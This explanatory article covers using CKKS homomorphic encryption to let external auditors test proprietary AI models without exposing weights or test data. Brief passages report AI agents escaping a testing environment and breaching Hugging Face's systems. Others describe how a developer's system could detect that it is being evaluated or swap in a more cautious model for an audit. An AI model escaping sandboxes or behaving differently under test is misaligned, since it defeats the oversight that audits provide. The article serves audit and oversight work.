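# Encrypted inference with CKKS for external audits of proprietary AI models

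## The audit problem and the proposal to use encryption

An external audit of an AI model is an examination by people who do not work for the company that built it. For the most capable systems, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines the practice as third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, plus evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep and secure access to non-public information. Much of this work is reading documents and interviewing staff, but some of it is giving the model test inputs and scoring its outputs. This testing is hard to arrange because the company doesn't want to hand over the model and the auditor doesn't want to hand over the test.

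Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer do arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them, is one proposed solution to the audit problem. CKKS, which Cheon, Kim, Kim and Song published in 2017, is a homomorphic scheme for approximate arithmetic on real and complex numbers. Since a neural network is mostly arithmetic on real numbers, CKKS is an obvious candidate for running one under encryption.

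Suppose a company sells a model that labels a photograph of a mole either "harmless" or "see a doctor". An auditor wants to know whether the model misses cancer more often on dark skin than on light skin, and has 2,000 unpublished photographs with biopsy results to test it on. The auditor would also like to test it on photographs that customers have uploaded, which may be blurrier and more unusual than those in a test set, but the patients in them never agreed to an audit.

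### What the company has to protect

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the network produces the right outputs for example inputs. The weights then stay fixed. Running the network on a new input is called inference, and this kind of audit requires only inference.

The calculation proceeds in layers. A linear layer takes a list of numbers $x$ and returns $Wx + b$, where $W$ is a table of weights and $b$ is a list of further weights, so it uses only multiplication and addition. An activation function, which is non-linear, is applied between the linear layers. Without it, they would be equivalent to a single linear layer. A common activation function, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

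A toy network might take the pair (2, 1) as input. One unit computes 1×2 − 3×1 = −1, which ReLU turns into 0. Another computes 0.5×2 + 1×1 = 2, which ReLU leaves unchanged. The last layer combines 0 and 2 into a raw score, called a logit, for each possible answer, say 1×0 + 0.5×2 = 1 for "harmless" and 2×0 + 1.5×2 = 3 for "see a doctor". The network outputs the answer with the larger logit. A language model works the same way but is vastly larger, and it has a logit for every word or word fragment that could come next.

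Anyone who has a model's weights and the layout of its layers can run it anywhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a closed model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Many safeguards are also built into the weights, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief could remove them and redistribute an unconstrained version. The *International AI Safety Report* identified no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, so the case for secrecy rests mainly on how bad a theft would be.

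### What the auditor and the users have to protect

A test measures a model's skill only if the model has not trained on it. If the 2,000 photographs and their biopsy results end up in the company's next training run, even by accident, the next audit will partly measure what the model has memorized. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Xu and colleagues, who found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in roughly half of the 31 models they tested.

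*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) gives two more reasons for secrecy. First, some test sets are themselves dangerous, such as those that measure a model's skill at cyberattacks. Second, a company that knows the scoring rule can tune its model to score well. If the auditor of the mole classifier counts only the share of cancers that the model catches, the company can raise that share by having the model send nearly everybody to a doctor. The paper draws a comparison with the Volkswagen scandal, in which software inferred that a car was undergoing an emissions test from the steering wheel's position, the speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure. An AI developer could do the same more easily, since it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the system throughout.

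An audit may also need to protect users' data. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* that assessing a model after its release requires data on how people use it, and that they knew of no provider that had made its interaction logs widely available, even in a privacy-preserving form. Researchers have already tried using CKKS to protect user data. *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (2026) describes a service that checks the actions of AI agents for safety while the users' data stay encrypted, on a server context that has no secret key.

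### What current arrangements expose

Most outside testers work through an API, a connection over which they send inputs to the company's servers and receive outputs. The company therefore receives every test item in readable form. It may promise not to log the traffic, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could check such a promise. Benchmark makers have withheld problems because of this doubt. The creators of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, let OpenAI's o3 model attempt only a "semi-private" set of problems, not the fully private set.

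The API doesn't fully protect the company either. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) note in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that others have used API access alone to work out characteristics of a model, extract its training data, and distill it, which means training a copy on its outputs. Logits are especially informative, and earlier work has shown that they can reveal the width of a language model's internal layers.

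The company could instead give the auditor the model's weights. The auditor could then run the model on its own machines and keep the test secret, but the company would lose control of its main asset. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator who has received a frontier model's unencrypted weights to protect a benchmark. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes the same choice between sharing prompts and sharing weights from inside Google. It then reports a pilot that avoided the choice by running a Gemini model in a secure enclave, which is hardware that hides data from the machine's operator.

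External evaluations have mostly been voluntary, so a developer who dislikes the terms can decline. Goyal and colleagues give a recent example of how narrow those terms can be. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, the only outside investigation was by three researchers, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

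### What homomorphic encryption offers

Ordinary encryption protects data in storage and in transit, but a computer has to decrypt the data before it can do anything with them. A homomorphic scheme removes that step. Write $\mathrm{Enc}$ for encryption, $\mathrm{Dec}$ for decryption with a secret key, and $f$ for the calculation someone wants done. The scheme supplies a matching operation $F$ on encrypted numbers such that

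$$\mathrm{Dec}(F(\mathrm{Enc}(x))) \approx f(x).$$

The sign is "approximately equal" because CKKS gives answers with a small error.

In the mole audit, the auditor would create a secret key, encrypt a photograph and send it to the company. The company would run its network on the encrypted photograph on its own machines and return encrypted logits, which only the auditor could decrypt. The company would not see the photograph or the result, and the auditor would not see the weights. Linear layers suit this well because they need only multiplication and addition. ReLU can't be computed exactly with those two operations, which causes much of the difficulty in practice.

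In the reverse arrangement, the company encrypts its weights and gives the encrypted model to the auditor, who can run it but needs the company's key to read any answer. Both arrangements are called encrypted inference, but they differ in who holds the key, who pays for the computation and who has the opportunity to cheat.

### How the proposal developed

The second version is closer to the wording of *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), a report on how AI developers could make claims that outsiders can check. The report recommended third-party auditing and acknowledged that developers have justifiable worries about trade secrets, personal information and misuse. Federated learning keeps training data on users' own devices, and differential privacy adds statistical noise so that nobody can pick out an individual's data. The report noted that these techniques,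 which were more popular at the time, don't stop anyone from stealing the model. It suggested that encrypted computation could prevent such theft and might let developers share sensitive models for auditing "in a more secure fashion".

Brundage and colleagues offered no protocol for such an audit. They noted that encryption adds computation and communication but did not estimate how much. They found open-source libraries too scarce and too hard for ordinary developers to use, so they recommended first building more and better ones, along with common benchmarks for comparing them.

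Bluemke, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, made the idea more exact. They treat an audit as a flow of information and ask who should learn what, when, and what they may then do with it. One obstacle is what they call the copy problem: once somebody has received a piece of information, no technical limit generally stops them from passing it on. API access avoids this for the weights, and creates it for the test. They split the task into parts, which look like this in the mole audit:

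- Input privacy means that a party can process information without being able to read it. The company runs its network on photographs it cannot see.
- Output privacy means that nobody can work backwards from the result to the inputs. The auditor cannot reconstruct the weights from 2,000 pairs of logits.
- Input verification means that the recipient can check where the inputs came from. The auditor can confirm which version of the model went into the test.
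- Output verification means that the recipient can check the processing itself. The auditor can confirm that the company carried out the computation it was asked to carry out.

They add a fifth part, flow governance, which concerns who has the authority to change the arrangement.

They list homomorphic encryption as a tool for input privacy, but warn that it needs heavy computation even for fairly simple tasks. For output privacy they rely on differential privacy, and for verification mainly on digital signatures and zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. On this account, encryption alone solves one part of the problem, and anyone who proposes it for an audit still has to explain how to solve the others. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, applied the same framework to remote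 evaluations of general-purpose models. They also put homomorphic encryption under input privacy, and judged in March 2025 that it was far from ready for modern language models.

Bucknall and colleagues shifted attention to the privacy of the auditor, or evaluator. Let $P_M$ be what the model owner wants to keep private and $R_M$ what the owner needs to know, and let $P_E$ and $R_E$ be the same for the evaluator. If $P_M \cap R_E$ is not empty, there is a privacy problem. If $P_E \cap R_M$ is also not empty, the problem is mutual. They argue that most earlier proposals for secure audits address only the owner's privacy. Several designs that use zero-knowledge proofs, for example, assume that the owner can see the whole audit.

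The company has no obvious need to see the test questions, but it does want assurance that the auditor is keeping to the agreed terms. The easy way to get that is to read the queries, which encryption prevents. Bucknall and colleagues suggest, as a hypothetical safeguard, that software might use the pattern of queries to detect an attempt to copy a model. A company that receives only encrypted queries could still count and time them, but could learn little else. Contracts or a cap on the number of queries would have to make up for this drawback.

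Their paper does not name homomorphic encryption. In the section on software, they discuss zero-knowledge proofs and then call for a cryptographic guarantee that an API's operator is not logging the evaluator's interactions. They knew of no existing work on such a guarantee. Homomorphic encryption would make it largely unnecessary, though it would not provide it. The company could still log every query, but it could not read the queries as long as the auditor's key stayed secret.

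One objection to hiding the test is that it limits how much the company can help the evaluators. After an outside evaluation of one of its models, Anthropic concluded that it could have helped the evaluators find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues answer that a company can help by telling the evaluators more about the model, even if they then spend time rediscovering things the company already knew. The objection seems strongest for open-ended searches for bad behaviour. It is much weaker for a fixed set of photographs with known answers, which is also the easiest kind of test to encrypt.

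### Four requirements

According to Reuel and colleagues, a good technical scheme for outside access would be easy for the provider to set up, would not leak model information to the auditor or audit information to the provider, and would not harm the provider's cybersecurity. Most of these criteria concern secrecy, but an audit must also produce a result that somebody can rely on. Together, these considerations give four requirements for encrypted inference.

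1. The weights stay hidden from the auditor, who must be unable to work them out from whatever the protocol reveals. Encrypting the data does not secure this. In the system that *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* (2026) describes, the owner of the data sees the intermediate values at every non-linear step. The paper expressly claims no confidentiality for the model, because those values cut the network into short segments that a determined client can recover one by one.

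2. The data stay hidden from the company. It must be unable to read the auditor's photographs or the model's verdicts on them. If the audit uses patients' records, these must not become readable to anyone who could not read them before.

3. The result is faithful. The encrypted run must give the answers that the original network would give on the same inputs in ordinary inference, with errors too small to change the audit's findings. CKKS is approximate and ReLU needs a workaround, so somebody has to measure this.

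4. The auditor has proof that the right model ran. A company could run a more cautious model under encryption than the one it sells, and do so with perfect accuracy. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) gives the parallel case of a lender that has to prove to an auditing firm that its credit scores come from the declared, approved model, without revealing that model's parameters.

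## How CKKS computes on encrypted real numbers

In the mole audit, the company receives the photographs encrypted, as ciphertexts. With CKKS, it can only add ciphertexts, multiply them, and shift the numbers inside them from one position to another. Everything the network computes must be built from these three operations.

This kind of encryption adds random noise to the message because an outsider could otherwise solve for the key. Earlier schemes kept the noise separate from the message so that decryption could remove it. In *Homomorphic Encryption for Arithmetic of Approximate Numbers*, Cheon, Kim and colleagues let the noise mix with the message's last digits. Measurements and ordinary computer arithmetic are already slightly wrong in their last digits, so a little more error there often does no harm, and giving up exactness lets long calculations run with much less computation.

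### The arithmetic in decimal

CKKS works internally on whole numbers, so the auditor first multiplies every number by a scale factor $\Delta$ and rounds. At a scale of 1,000, 1.5 becomes 1,500 and 2.25 becomes 2,250. Their sum, 3,750, is still at scale 1,000 and represents 3.75. Their product, 3,375,000, is at scale 1,000,000 because both factors were scaled by 1,000. Dividing the product by 1,000, a step called rescaling, gives 3,375, which represents 3.375 at the original scale.

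Now suppose that encryption adds one unit of noise to each factor. The company then multiplies 1,501 by 2,251 and gets 3,378,751. Rescaling and rounding give 3,379, so the auditor reads 3.379 where the right answer is 3.375. Almost all of the error comes from the cross terms, in which the noise of one factor multiplies the other factor:

$$(m_1+e_1)(m_2+e_2) = m_1m_2 + m_1e_2 + m_2e_1 + e_1e_2.$$

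When two numbers are multiplied, their relative errors roughly add. The factors were off by 0.067% and 0.044%, and the product, before rounding, is off by 0.111%. A larger scale reduces all three errors, and real systems often use one around $2^{40}$, about a trillion.

Ordinary floating-point arithmetic loses precision in much the same way. Cheon and colleagues prove that multiplying $d$ numbers under CKKS loses at most one more bit of precision than multiplying them unencrypted. When they raised encrypted numbers to the power of 1,024 by squaring them ten times, the loss stayed under 10.1 bits.

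### Encoding a vector as a polynomial

Encrypting one number at a time would be very wasteful. CKKS packs a whole vector into one polynomial from the ring

$$R = \mathbb{Z}[X]/(X^N+1).$$

CKKS computes on polynomials with integer coefficients and degree less than $N$, where $N$ is a power of two. Multiplication treats $X^N$ as $-1$, so products have at most $N$ coefficients.

A polynomial of this kind can hold $N/2$ numbers, each in its own slot. To encode numbers $z_1, \dots, z_{N/2}$, the auditor finds the polynomial $m$ whose values at $N/2$ fixed points $\zeta_j$ are the scaled numbers, and rounds its coefficients:

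$$m(\zeta_j) \approx \Delta z_j.$$

The points are the $N$ complex numbers at which $X^N+1$ equals zero. They come in conjugate pairs, and the value at one point in a pair determines the value at the other, so only half of the points can serve as slots.

Take $N = 4$, which gives two slots, and encode the pair (2, 1) that went into the toy network. At scale 1,000 the result is

$$m(X) = 1500 + 354X - 354X^3.$$

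Evaluating the polynomial at the two points gives about 2,000.6 and 999.4, so the auditor would read back 2.0006 and 0.9994. This small error comes from rounding the coefficients, before any encryption.

CKKS uses this encoding because polynomials add and multiply point by point. If two polynomials have the values 3 and 5 at some point, their product has the value 15 there. One polynomial multiplication therefore multiplies all the slots at once.

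*nGraph-HE2* (Boemer, Cammarota and colleagues, 2019), a software framework from Intel for running neural networks under CKKS, gives each slot to a different input. With $N = 4{,}096$ there are 2,048 slots, so the auditor could put the first pixel of all 2,000 mole photographs in one ciphertext, the second pixel in the next, and so on. The company would process the entire test set in one pass. Putting many pixels of one photograph in the same ciphertext instead gives a faster answer for a single photograph, but the company has to move numbers between slots.

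### Encrypting and decrypting

The auditor's secret key is a polynomial $s$ whose coefficients are all −1, 0 or 1. To make a public key, the auditor picks a random polynomial $a$ and some small noise $e$ and computes

$$b = -as + e \pmod q.$$

Here $q$, the modulus, is a very large whole number, and "mod $q$" means that coefficients wrap around when they pass it, as hours do on a clock. Anyone with the pair $(b, a)$ can encrypt a message $m$ by picking a random small polynomial $v$ and fresh noise $e_0, e_1$:

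$$(c_0, c_1) = v\cdot(b, a) + (m + e_0,\; e_1) \pmod q.$$

The ciphertext is this pair. To decrypt it, the auditor computes

$$c_0 + c_1 s = m + e \pmod q,$$

where $e$ now stands for all the noise together.

An example with whole numbers in place of polynomials shows how encryption hides the message and decryption recovers it. Let $q$ be 100,000,000, the secret key 7, and the random number $c_1$ 12,345,678. To encrypt 1,500 with one unit of noise, the auditor computes 1,501 − 7 × 12,345,678, which wraps around modulo $q$ to $c_0$ = 13,581,755. The company sees only $c_0$ and $c_1$. To decrypt, the auditor adds 7 × 12,345,678 to $c_0$ and gets 100,001,501, then subtracts $q$ to get 1,501, which represents 1.501.

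An attacker could find this key by trying small numbers, but a real key has thousands of coefficients, too many to guess this way. Without the noise, an attacker who knew $a$ and $as$ could solve for $s$ with simple algebra. The noise prevents this by making every coefficient slightly wrong. The ring learning-with-errors problem is to distinguish pairs $(a, as+e)$ from pairs of random polynomials, and the security of CKKS depends on nobody being able to solve it at the sizes in use. This protects the auditor against a company that sees only ciphertexts and public keys, but someone who also receives decrypted results with the noise included can sometimes recover the key.

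### Adding, multiplying and evaluation keys

To add two ciphertexts, the company adds their first parts and their second parts. The noise adds up too, but remains small.

Multiplication takes more work. Let the two ciphertexts be $(b_1, a_1)$ and $(b_2, a_2)$. They decrypt to $b_1 + a_1s$ and $b_2 + a_2s$, and the product of these is

$$b_1b_2 + (a_1b_2 + a_2b_1)\,s + a_1a_2\,s^2.$$

The company can compute the three coefficients, $d_0$, $d_1$ and $d_2$, without knowing $s$. But the ciphertext now has three parts, and decrypting it requires $s^2$ as well as $s$. Further multiplications would introduce higher powers of $s$ and add more parts to the ciphertext.

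Relinearization turns the three parts back into two. It needs an evaluation key, which the auditor makes in advance and sends to the company. This key is an encryption of $s^2$, multiplied by a large number $P$, under the key $s$ itself:

$$\mathrm{evk} = (b', a'), \qquad b' = -a's + e' + P s^2 \pmod{Pq}.$$

The company multiplies $d_2$ by this key, divides by $P$, and adds the result to $(d_0, d_1)$. This gives an ordinary pair that decrypts to nearly the same product. Multiplying by $d_2$, which has enormous coefficients, magnifies the evaluation key's noise. Dividing by $P$ shrinks that noise, which would otherwise overwhelm the message.

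An evaluation key lets the company compute on encrypted data but not decrypt it. This also requires assuming that it is safe to publish a value derived from the secret key, encrypted under that same key. Cryptographers generally accept this assumption, though it does not follow from ring learning-with-errors alone.

### Shifting numbers between slots

A weighted sum over numbers in the same ciphertext needs rotation, which shifts every number to another slot. Rotation replaces $X$ with a suitable power $X^k$ throughout a polynomial, which permutes the polynomial's values at the fixed evaluation points. With $N = 4$, replacing $X$ with $X^3$ swaps the two slots.

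The first unit of the toy network computes 1×2 − 3×1. The company multiplies an encryption of (2, 1) by the weights (1, −3) to get (2, −3), rotates a copy to get (−3, 2), and adds the two. Both slots now hold −1, which is the unit's value before ReLU.

Replacing $X$ in the ciphertext also replaces it in the secret key, so the company needs an evaluation key to convert the ciphertext back to the original key $s$. Each size of shift needs its own evaluation key. By default, Microsoft's open-source encryption library SEAL makes keys only for shifts by powers of two and combines these to produce other shifts, which saves storage but is slower.

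### Levels and bootstrapping

A ciphertext supports only a limited number of multiplications because each rescaling shrinks its modulus. Before the wrap-around, a ciphertext satisfies $c_0 + c_1s = m + e + kq$ for some unknown integer $k$. Dividing everything by 1,000 brings the message back to its proper scale, but it also turns multiples of $q$ into multiples of $q/1{,}000$, so the new modulus is $q/1{,}000$.

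Suppose the auditor starts with a modulus of $10^{14}$. Three multiplications, each followed by a rescaling, reduce it to $10^{11}$, then $10^8$, then $10^5$. The number 3,379 still fits. If the company multiplies it by 1,501, the product is 5,071,879, which wraps around to 71,879, and the message is lost. This ciphertext started with three levels and has used them all. Additions use no levels, and multiplications done side by side share one, so the number of levels a computation needs is the length of its longest chain of multiplications that depend on each other. Practical libraries build the modulus as a product of primes of roughly 30 to 60 bits each, and every rescaling removes one prime.

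Without rescaling, each squaring would double the number of bits in the scale, so a 40-bit scale would grow to 40,960 bits after ten squarings. Cheon and colleagues used rescaling to do the same ten squarings with a modulus of only 440 bits.

A deep network still runs out of levels. The auditor could quickly decrypt the exhausted ciphertext and encrypt it again, but this requires a round trip between the company and the auditor and reveals an intermediate value of the company's network to the auditor. *Bootstrapping for Approximate Homomorphic Encryption* (Cheon, Han and colleagues, 2018) describes how the company can refresh the ciphertext on its own, without the secret key.

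In the toy version with secret key 7, the exhausted ciphertext satisfies $c_0 + 7c_1$ = 3,379 + 100,000$k$. The company can declare the modulus to be $10^{14}$ again, which restores the ciphertext's levels. But 100,000$k$ no longer wraps around to zero, so the ciphertext decrypts to 3,379 + 100,000$k$ instead of 3,379. The company has to remove 100,000$k$ without seeing its value.

Taking a remainder is neither an addition nor a multiplication, so bootstrapping uses a sine wave instead. If $q_0$ is the old modulus, the function

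$$t \mapsto \frac{q_0}{2\pi}\sin\!\left(\frac{2\pi t}{q_0}\right)$$

has the same value whatever $k$ is, and for small messages it nearly equals the message. Here it gives 3,354 for 3,379, an error of 0.7%. Real parameters make the message a much smaller fraction of $q_0$, which makes the error much smaller. The company computes a polynomial that closely follows the sine.

The unwanted multiples are in the polynomial's coefficients, but the company's arithmetic acts on the slots, so the company has to move the coefficients into slots, apply the sine, and move them back. Each move is a large linear transform that requires many rotations. Bootstrapping also uses up levels, so the modulus must be large enough for the bootstrapping and for some useful work before the next bootstrapping.

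Bootstrapping is by far the slowest single operation in CKKS. The 2018 procedure took about one second per slot in amortized time (total time divided by the number of slots processed together). *Improved Bootstrapping for Approximate Homomorphic Encryption*, by Chen, Song and Chillotti, reduced this to about 0.01 seconds by reorganizing the linear transforms.

Bootstrapping is the slowest single operation in encrypted inference, but it accounts for less of a whole network's running time than is often claimed. *FIONA* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares four published breakdowns of running time, in which operations with the network's unencrypted weights took between 51% and 68% of the total. For ResNet-32, an image classifier, these operations took 51.6% and bootstrapping took 45.3%. Even a small network needs a great many multiplications by weights and comparatively few bootstrapping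 operations. Bootstrapping also requires a larger modulus, which slows down every other operation, and such breakdowns don't show this effect.

### Choosing the parameters

The auditor has to choose $N$ and the modulus before encrypting anything, and each choice constrains the other. Greater precision needs a larger scale, so each level uses more digits of the modulus. A deeper network needs more levels or bootstrapping. Greater precision and greater depth therefore both require a larger modulus, which makes ring learning-with-errors easier to solve if the amount of noise stays the same. Increasing $N$ restores security but makes every ciphertext bigger and every operation slower.

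Cheon and colleagues used the rule

$$N \ge \frac{\lambda + 110}{7.2}\,\log_2(Pq),$$

where $\lambda$ is the security level, meaning that the best known attack takes about $2^\lambda$ steps. To raise numbers to the 16th power they needed four levels and a modulus of 150 binary digits. $P$ was about as large, so $\log_2(Pq)$ came to 300. At the security level of 80 that they used, the rule gives at least 7,917, and the next power of two is 8,192. The usual target today is 128. The rule then gives 9,917, so $N$ has to double to 16,384 for the same calculation.

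With $N = 32{,}768$ and a modulus of 440 binary digits, which Cheon and colleagues used to compute the 1,024th power, a fresh ciphertext takes up about 3.6 megabytes. The 16,384 numbers it can hold would take up one fifty-fifth of that space in ordinary 32-bit form. One evaluation key is twice as large as the ciphertext.

Boemer and colleagues timed the individual operations in SEAL at a security level of 128. The times below are in microseconds, and $L$ is the number of primes in the modulus.

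| Operation | N = 4,096, L = 2 | N = 8,192, L = 4 | N = 16,384, L = 8 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Add two ciphertexts | 16 | 59 | 237 |
| Multiply by an unencrypted vector | 58 | 234 | 936 |
| Multiply two ciphertexts | 155 | 709 | 3,482 |
| Relinearize | 936 | 4,636 | 27,681 |
| Rescale | 440 | 2,224 | 10,189 |
| Rotate by one slot | 1,098 | 5,294 | 30,338 |
| Rotate by a random amount | 4,683 | 25,270 | 158,905 |
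| Encrypt | 1,514 | 4,808 | 16,941 |
| Decrypt | 54 | 214 | 883 |

From the first column to the last, $N$ and $L$ both grow fourfold, so a ciphertext holds sixteen times as much data. Multiplying by an unencrypted vector takes sixteen times as long. Relinearizing takes thirty times as long, because its work grows faster than the number of primes. Going from two primes to eight therefore adds much more computation than the extra multiplications alone would suggest. The number of slots also grows fourfold, which offsets part of the added time per photograph if the auditor has enough photographs to fill them. An auditor with one photograph, using the one-slot-per-photograph layout, would face the full increase in computing time and leave every other slot empty.

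### Why unencrypted weights are cheaper

If the company runs the network on its own machines, it has no need to encrypt the weights. Multiplying a ciphertext $(c_0, c_1)$ by an unencrypted polynomial $w$ gives $(wc_0, wc_1)$, which decrypts to

$$wc_0 + wc_1s = w(m+e).$$

No $s^2$ appears, so there is nothing to relinearize and no need for an evaluation key. In the timings above, multiplying two ciphertexts and relinearizing takes 19 times as long as multiplying by an unencrypted vector at $N = 4{,}096$, and 33 times as long at $N = 16{,}384$. An auditor who received an encrypted model would have to use the slower multiplication for every weight.

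Both kinds of multiplication need rescaling, because a weight such as 0.5 also has to become a whole number, 500 at scale 1,000. If the company rescaled after every multiplication, the gap at $N = 16{,}384$ would shrink to less than four to one. The company can instead add up all the products in a weighted sum and rescale only the total. When Boemer and colleagues did this with CryptoNets, a small network for recognizing handwritten digits, the time for a batch on one processor thread fell from 243 seconds to 30.

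Peng and colleagues measured such a sum more recently. With $N = 8{,}192$, a sum of 64 ciphertexts with unencrypted weights took 14.16 milliseconds, or 0.22 milliseconds per term, close to the 0.234 milliseconds that Boemer and colleagues had found for one multiplication. When the weights applied to each ciphertext were all 1 or all −1, so the computer only had to add or subtract, the same sum took 0.96 milliseconds. Multiplication by unencrypted numbers, though the faster kind, is therefore still much slower than addition.

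### Division and comparison

Additions and multiplications can produce any polynomial, and a polynomial can come close to many other functions over a limited range. Cheon and colleagues compute the inverse $1/x$ this way. They set $y = 1 - x$ and use the fact that

$$\frac{1}{x} \approx (1+y)(1+y^2)(1+y^4)\cdots$$

For $x = 0.8$, the first three factors give 1.2 × 1.04 × 1.0016 = 1.249997, and the right answer is 1.25. For $x = 3$, the same three factors give −85 instead of 0.333, and further factors make it worse. The formula works only when $x$ is close enough to 1. A program working on unencrypted data could check this first, but the company can't see $x$, so somebody has to establish beforehand that every value will be close enough.

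Comparison is harder. ReLU depends on whether a number is positive, and the company can't see the sign of an encrypted number. No polynomial matches ReLU exactly either, because ReLU has a sharp corner at zero. The company must therefore either replace ReLU with a polynomial that is close enough, or send the encrypted number to the key holder, who can decrypt it and apply the real ReLU. The same is true of max-pooling, a common step in image classifiers that keeps the largest of several neighbouring values.

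### How firm the security assumption is

In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for some versions of ring learning-with-errors in rings where $N$ is a power of two, the kind CKKS uses. Its running time grows roughly as $N^{\log N}$, much more slowly than the exponential growth cryptographers had relied on. Aaronson (2026) concludes in *Now It Can Be Told* that the problem no longer counts as hard for quantum computers in theory, although the algorithm is impractical.

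According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, even $2^{1000}$ quantum operations would still fall far short of breaking the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two US standards from the same mathematical family as CKKS. Anthropic found no better way to attack the family's mainstream systems with ordinary computers. CIRG mentions separate recent attacks that use ordinary computers and run slightly faster than exponential time.

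These estimates don't carry over directly to CKKS. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the advantage appears only when the ring's degree, here $N$, is extremely large, while the standards keep it at 256, 512 or 1,024. ML-KEM and ML-DSA reach higher security by adding more components of the same size. CKKS instead increases $N$, to 4,096 and well beyond, so the new result is more relevant to it. Ryan adds that the sizes of the modulus and the noise strongly affect whether an attack succeeds, and CKKS needs much larger moduli than the standards do. This is not a practical attack on CKKS, but it is a reason to estimate the security of CKKS's own parameters before anyone sends patients' photographs, because the company could store the ciphertexts and try to decrypt them decades later with a better computer.

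### Exact schemes

Song's *Introduction to CKKS* lists BGV, BFV and TFHE as the main homomorphic schemes suited to whole numbers and true-or-false values, and CKKS as the main one suited to real numbers.

BGV and BFV compute exactly, but they keep only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number $t$. If $t$ is 1,000,000, the product of 1,500 and 2,250 comes back as 375,000 instead of 3,375,000. The result loses its leading digit, which matters most in a logit. A larger $t$ helps, but exact products double in length with each successive multiplication, so a deep network would need an extremely large $t$. Rounding off the low digits would solve this, as it does in CKKS, but in BGV and BFV rounding takes about as much computation as bootstrapping. These schemes are better suited to counting, such as when an auditor wants only an encrypted total of missed cancers and has no use for approximation.

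TFHE typically encrypts single bits or very small numbers, and its bootstrapping can look up a value in a table while refreshing the ciphertext. These lookups allow comparisons, so TFHE can compute ReLU exactly. But Cheon and colleagues pointed out in their paper on CKKS bootstrapping that encrypting data in such small pieces greatly increases its size. Boemer and colleagues also note that TFHE performs poorly on the large matrix multiplications that make up most of a network. One hybrid, Chimera, computes the linear layers in CKKS or BFV and ReLU in TFHE, though converting ciphertexts between the schemes may itself require a lot of computation.

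An exact scheme also returns the same answer every time. Under CKKS, an auditor who encrypts the same photograph twice gets slightly different logits, because each encryption adds different noise. A difference in the third decimal place doesn't change the label when the logits are 1 and 3, as in the toy network, but it could when the two logits are nearly tied.

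## Deciding who holds the keys and who runs the model

Anyone with a CKKS secret key can read everything encrypted under it, and whoever runs the computation decides what goes into the result. The parties to an audit have to assign these two roles before they encrypt anything. The mole classifier could be audited in three ways. The auditor could encrypt the test photographs and have the company run its ordinary weights on them. The company could encrypt its weights and let the auditor or a third party run the model. Or a hospital could supply patients' records that neither the company nor the auditor may read. In that case, the key would be split so that the parties decrypt only totals, such as the number of missed cancers.

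| | Encrypted tests | Encrypted model | Shared key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can decrypt | The auditor | The company | The key holders, acting together |
| Who runs the model | The company | The auditor or a third party | The company or a third party |
| What the company sees | The number, size and timing of queries | The logits, unless the auditor masks them | Encrypted records, and any totals opened to it |
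| What the auditor sees | Logits for every photograph | Logits for every photograph | Totals only |
| Who trusts whom | The auditor trusts the company to run the right model | The auditor trusts the company to supply the right model and to decrypt; the company trusts the auditor to submit only results | The hospital trusts the company to compute only the agreed totals; the auditor trusts the hospital's records and the company's model |

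Intoci, Sav and colleagues (2023) built *slytHErin*, a software framework that runs neural networks under CKKS with the data, the model, or both encrypted. They designed it for paid prediction services, but the same set-ups can be used for an audit.

### Encrypting the tests

In the usual form of encrypted inference, the auditor holds the keys and the company runs the model. Before the auditor makes the keys, the company has to tell them how many levels its network needs and which rotations it uses. The auditor then uploads the evaluation keys, which are large. The *Cerium* paper (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which describes a framework for encrypted inference on graphics processors, puts them at 10 to 50 gigabytes for typical machine-learning workloads.

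The weights never leave the company, so their safety doesn't depend on the encryption. If somebody broke CKKS in twenty years, that would expose the photographs but not the weights. The company does reveal something about its network's design, because the number of CKKS levels gives a rough indication of the network's depth.

The auditor can read anything encrypted under its own key. This is fine for the auditor's own 2,000 photographs, but it would be a problem if customers encrypted the photographs they uploaded under that key.

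### Encrypting the model

An auditor who doesn't want to send the test anywhere, even encrypted, could ask for the model instead. The company encrypts the model's weights under its own key, and the auditor runs the model on unencrypted photographs. Intoci and colleagues suggest this setup for customers who want to try a model before buying it.

From the first layer's output onwards, both the weights and the values in the network are encrypted, so the auditor's computer has to multiply ciphertexts by ciphertexts, which is slower. The timings by Boemer and colleagues suggest a large slowdown, but Intoci and colleagues found a small one for a whole network. They ran a 50-layer classifier of handwritten digits on a batch of 585 images. Each image took 4.26 seconds with encrypted data and unencrypted weights, and 4.62 seconds, about 8% more, with encrypted weights and unencrypted data.

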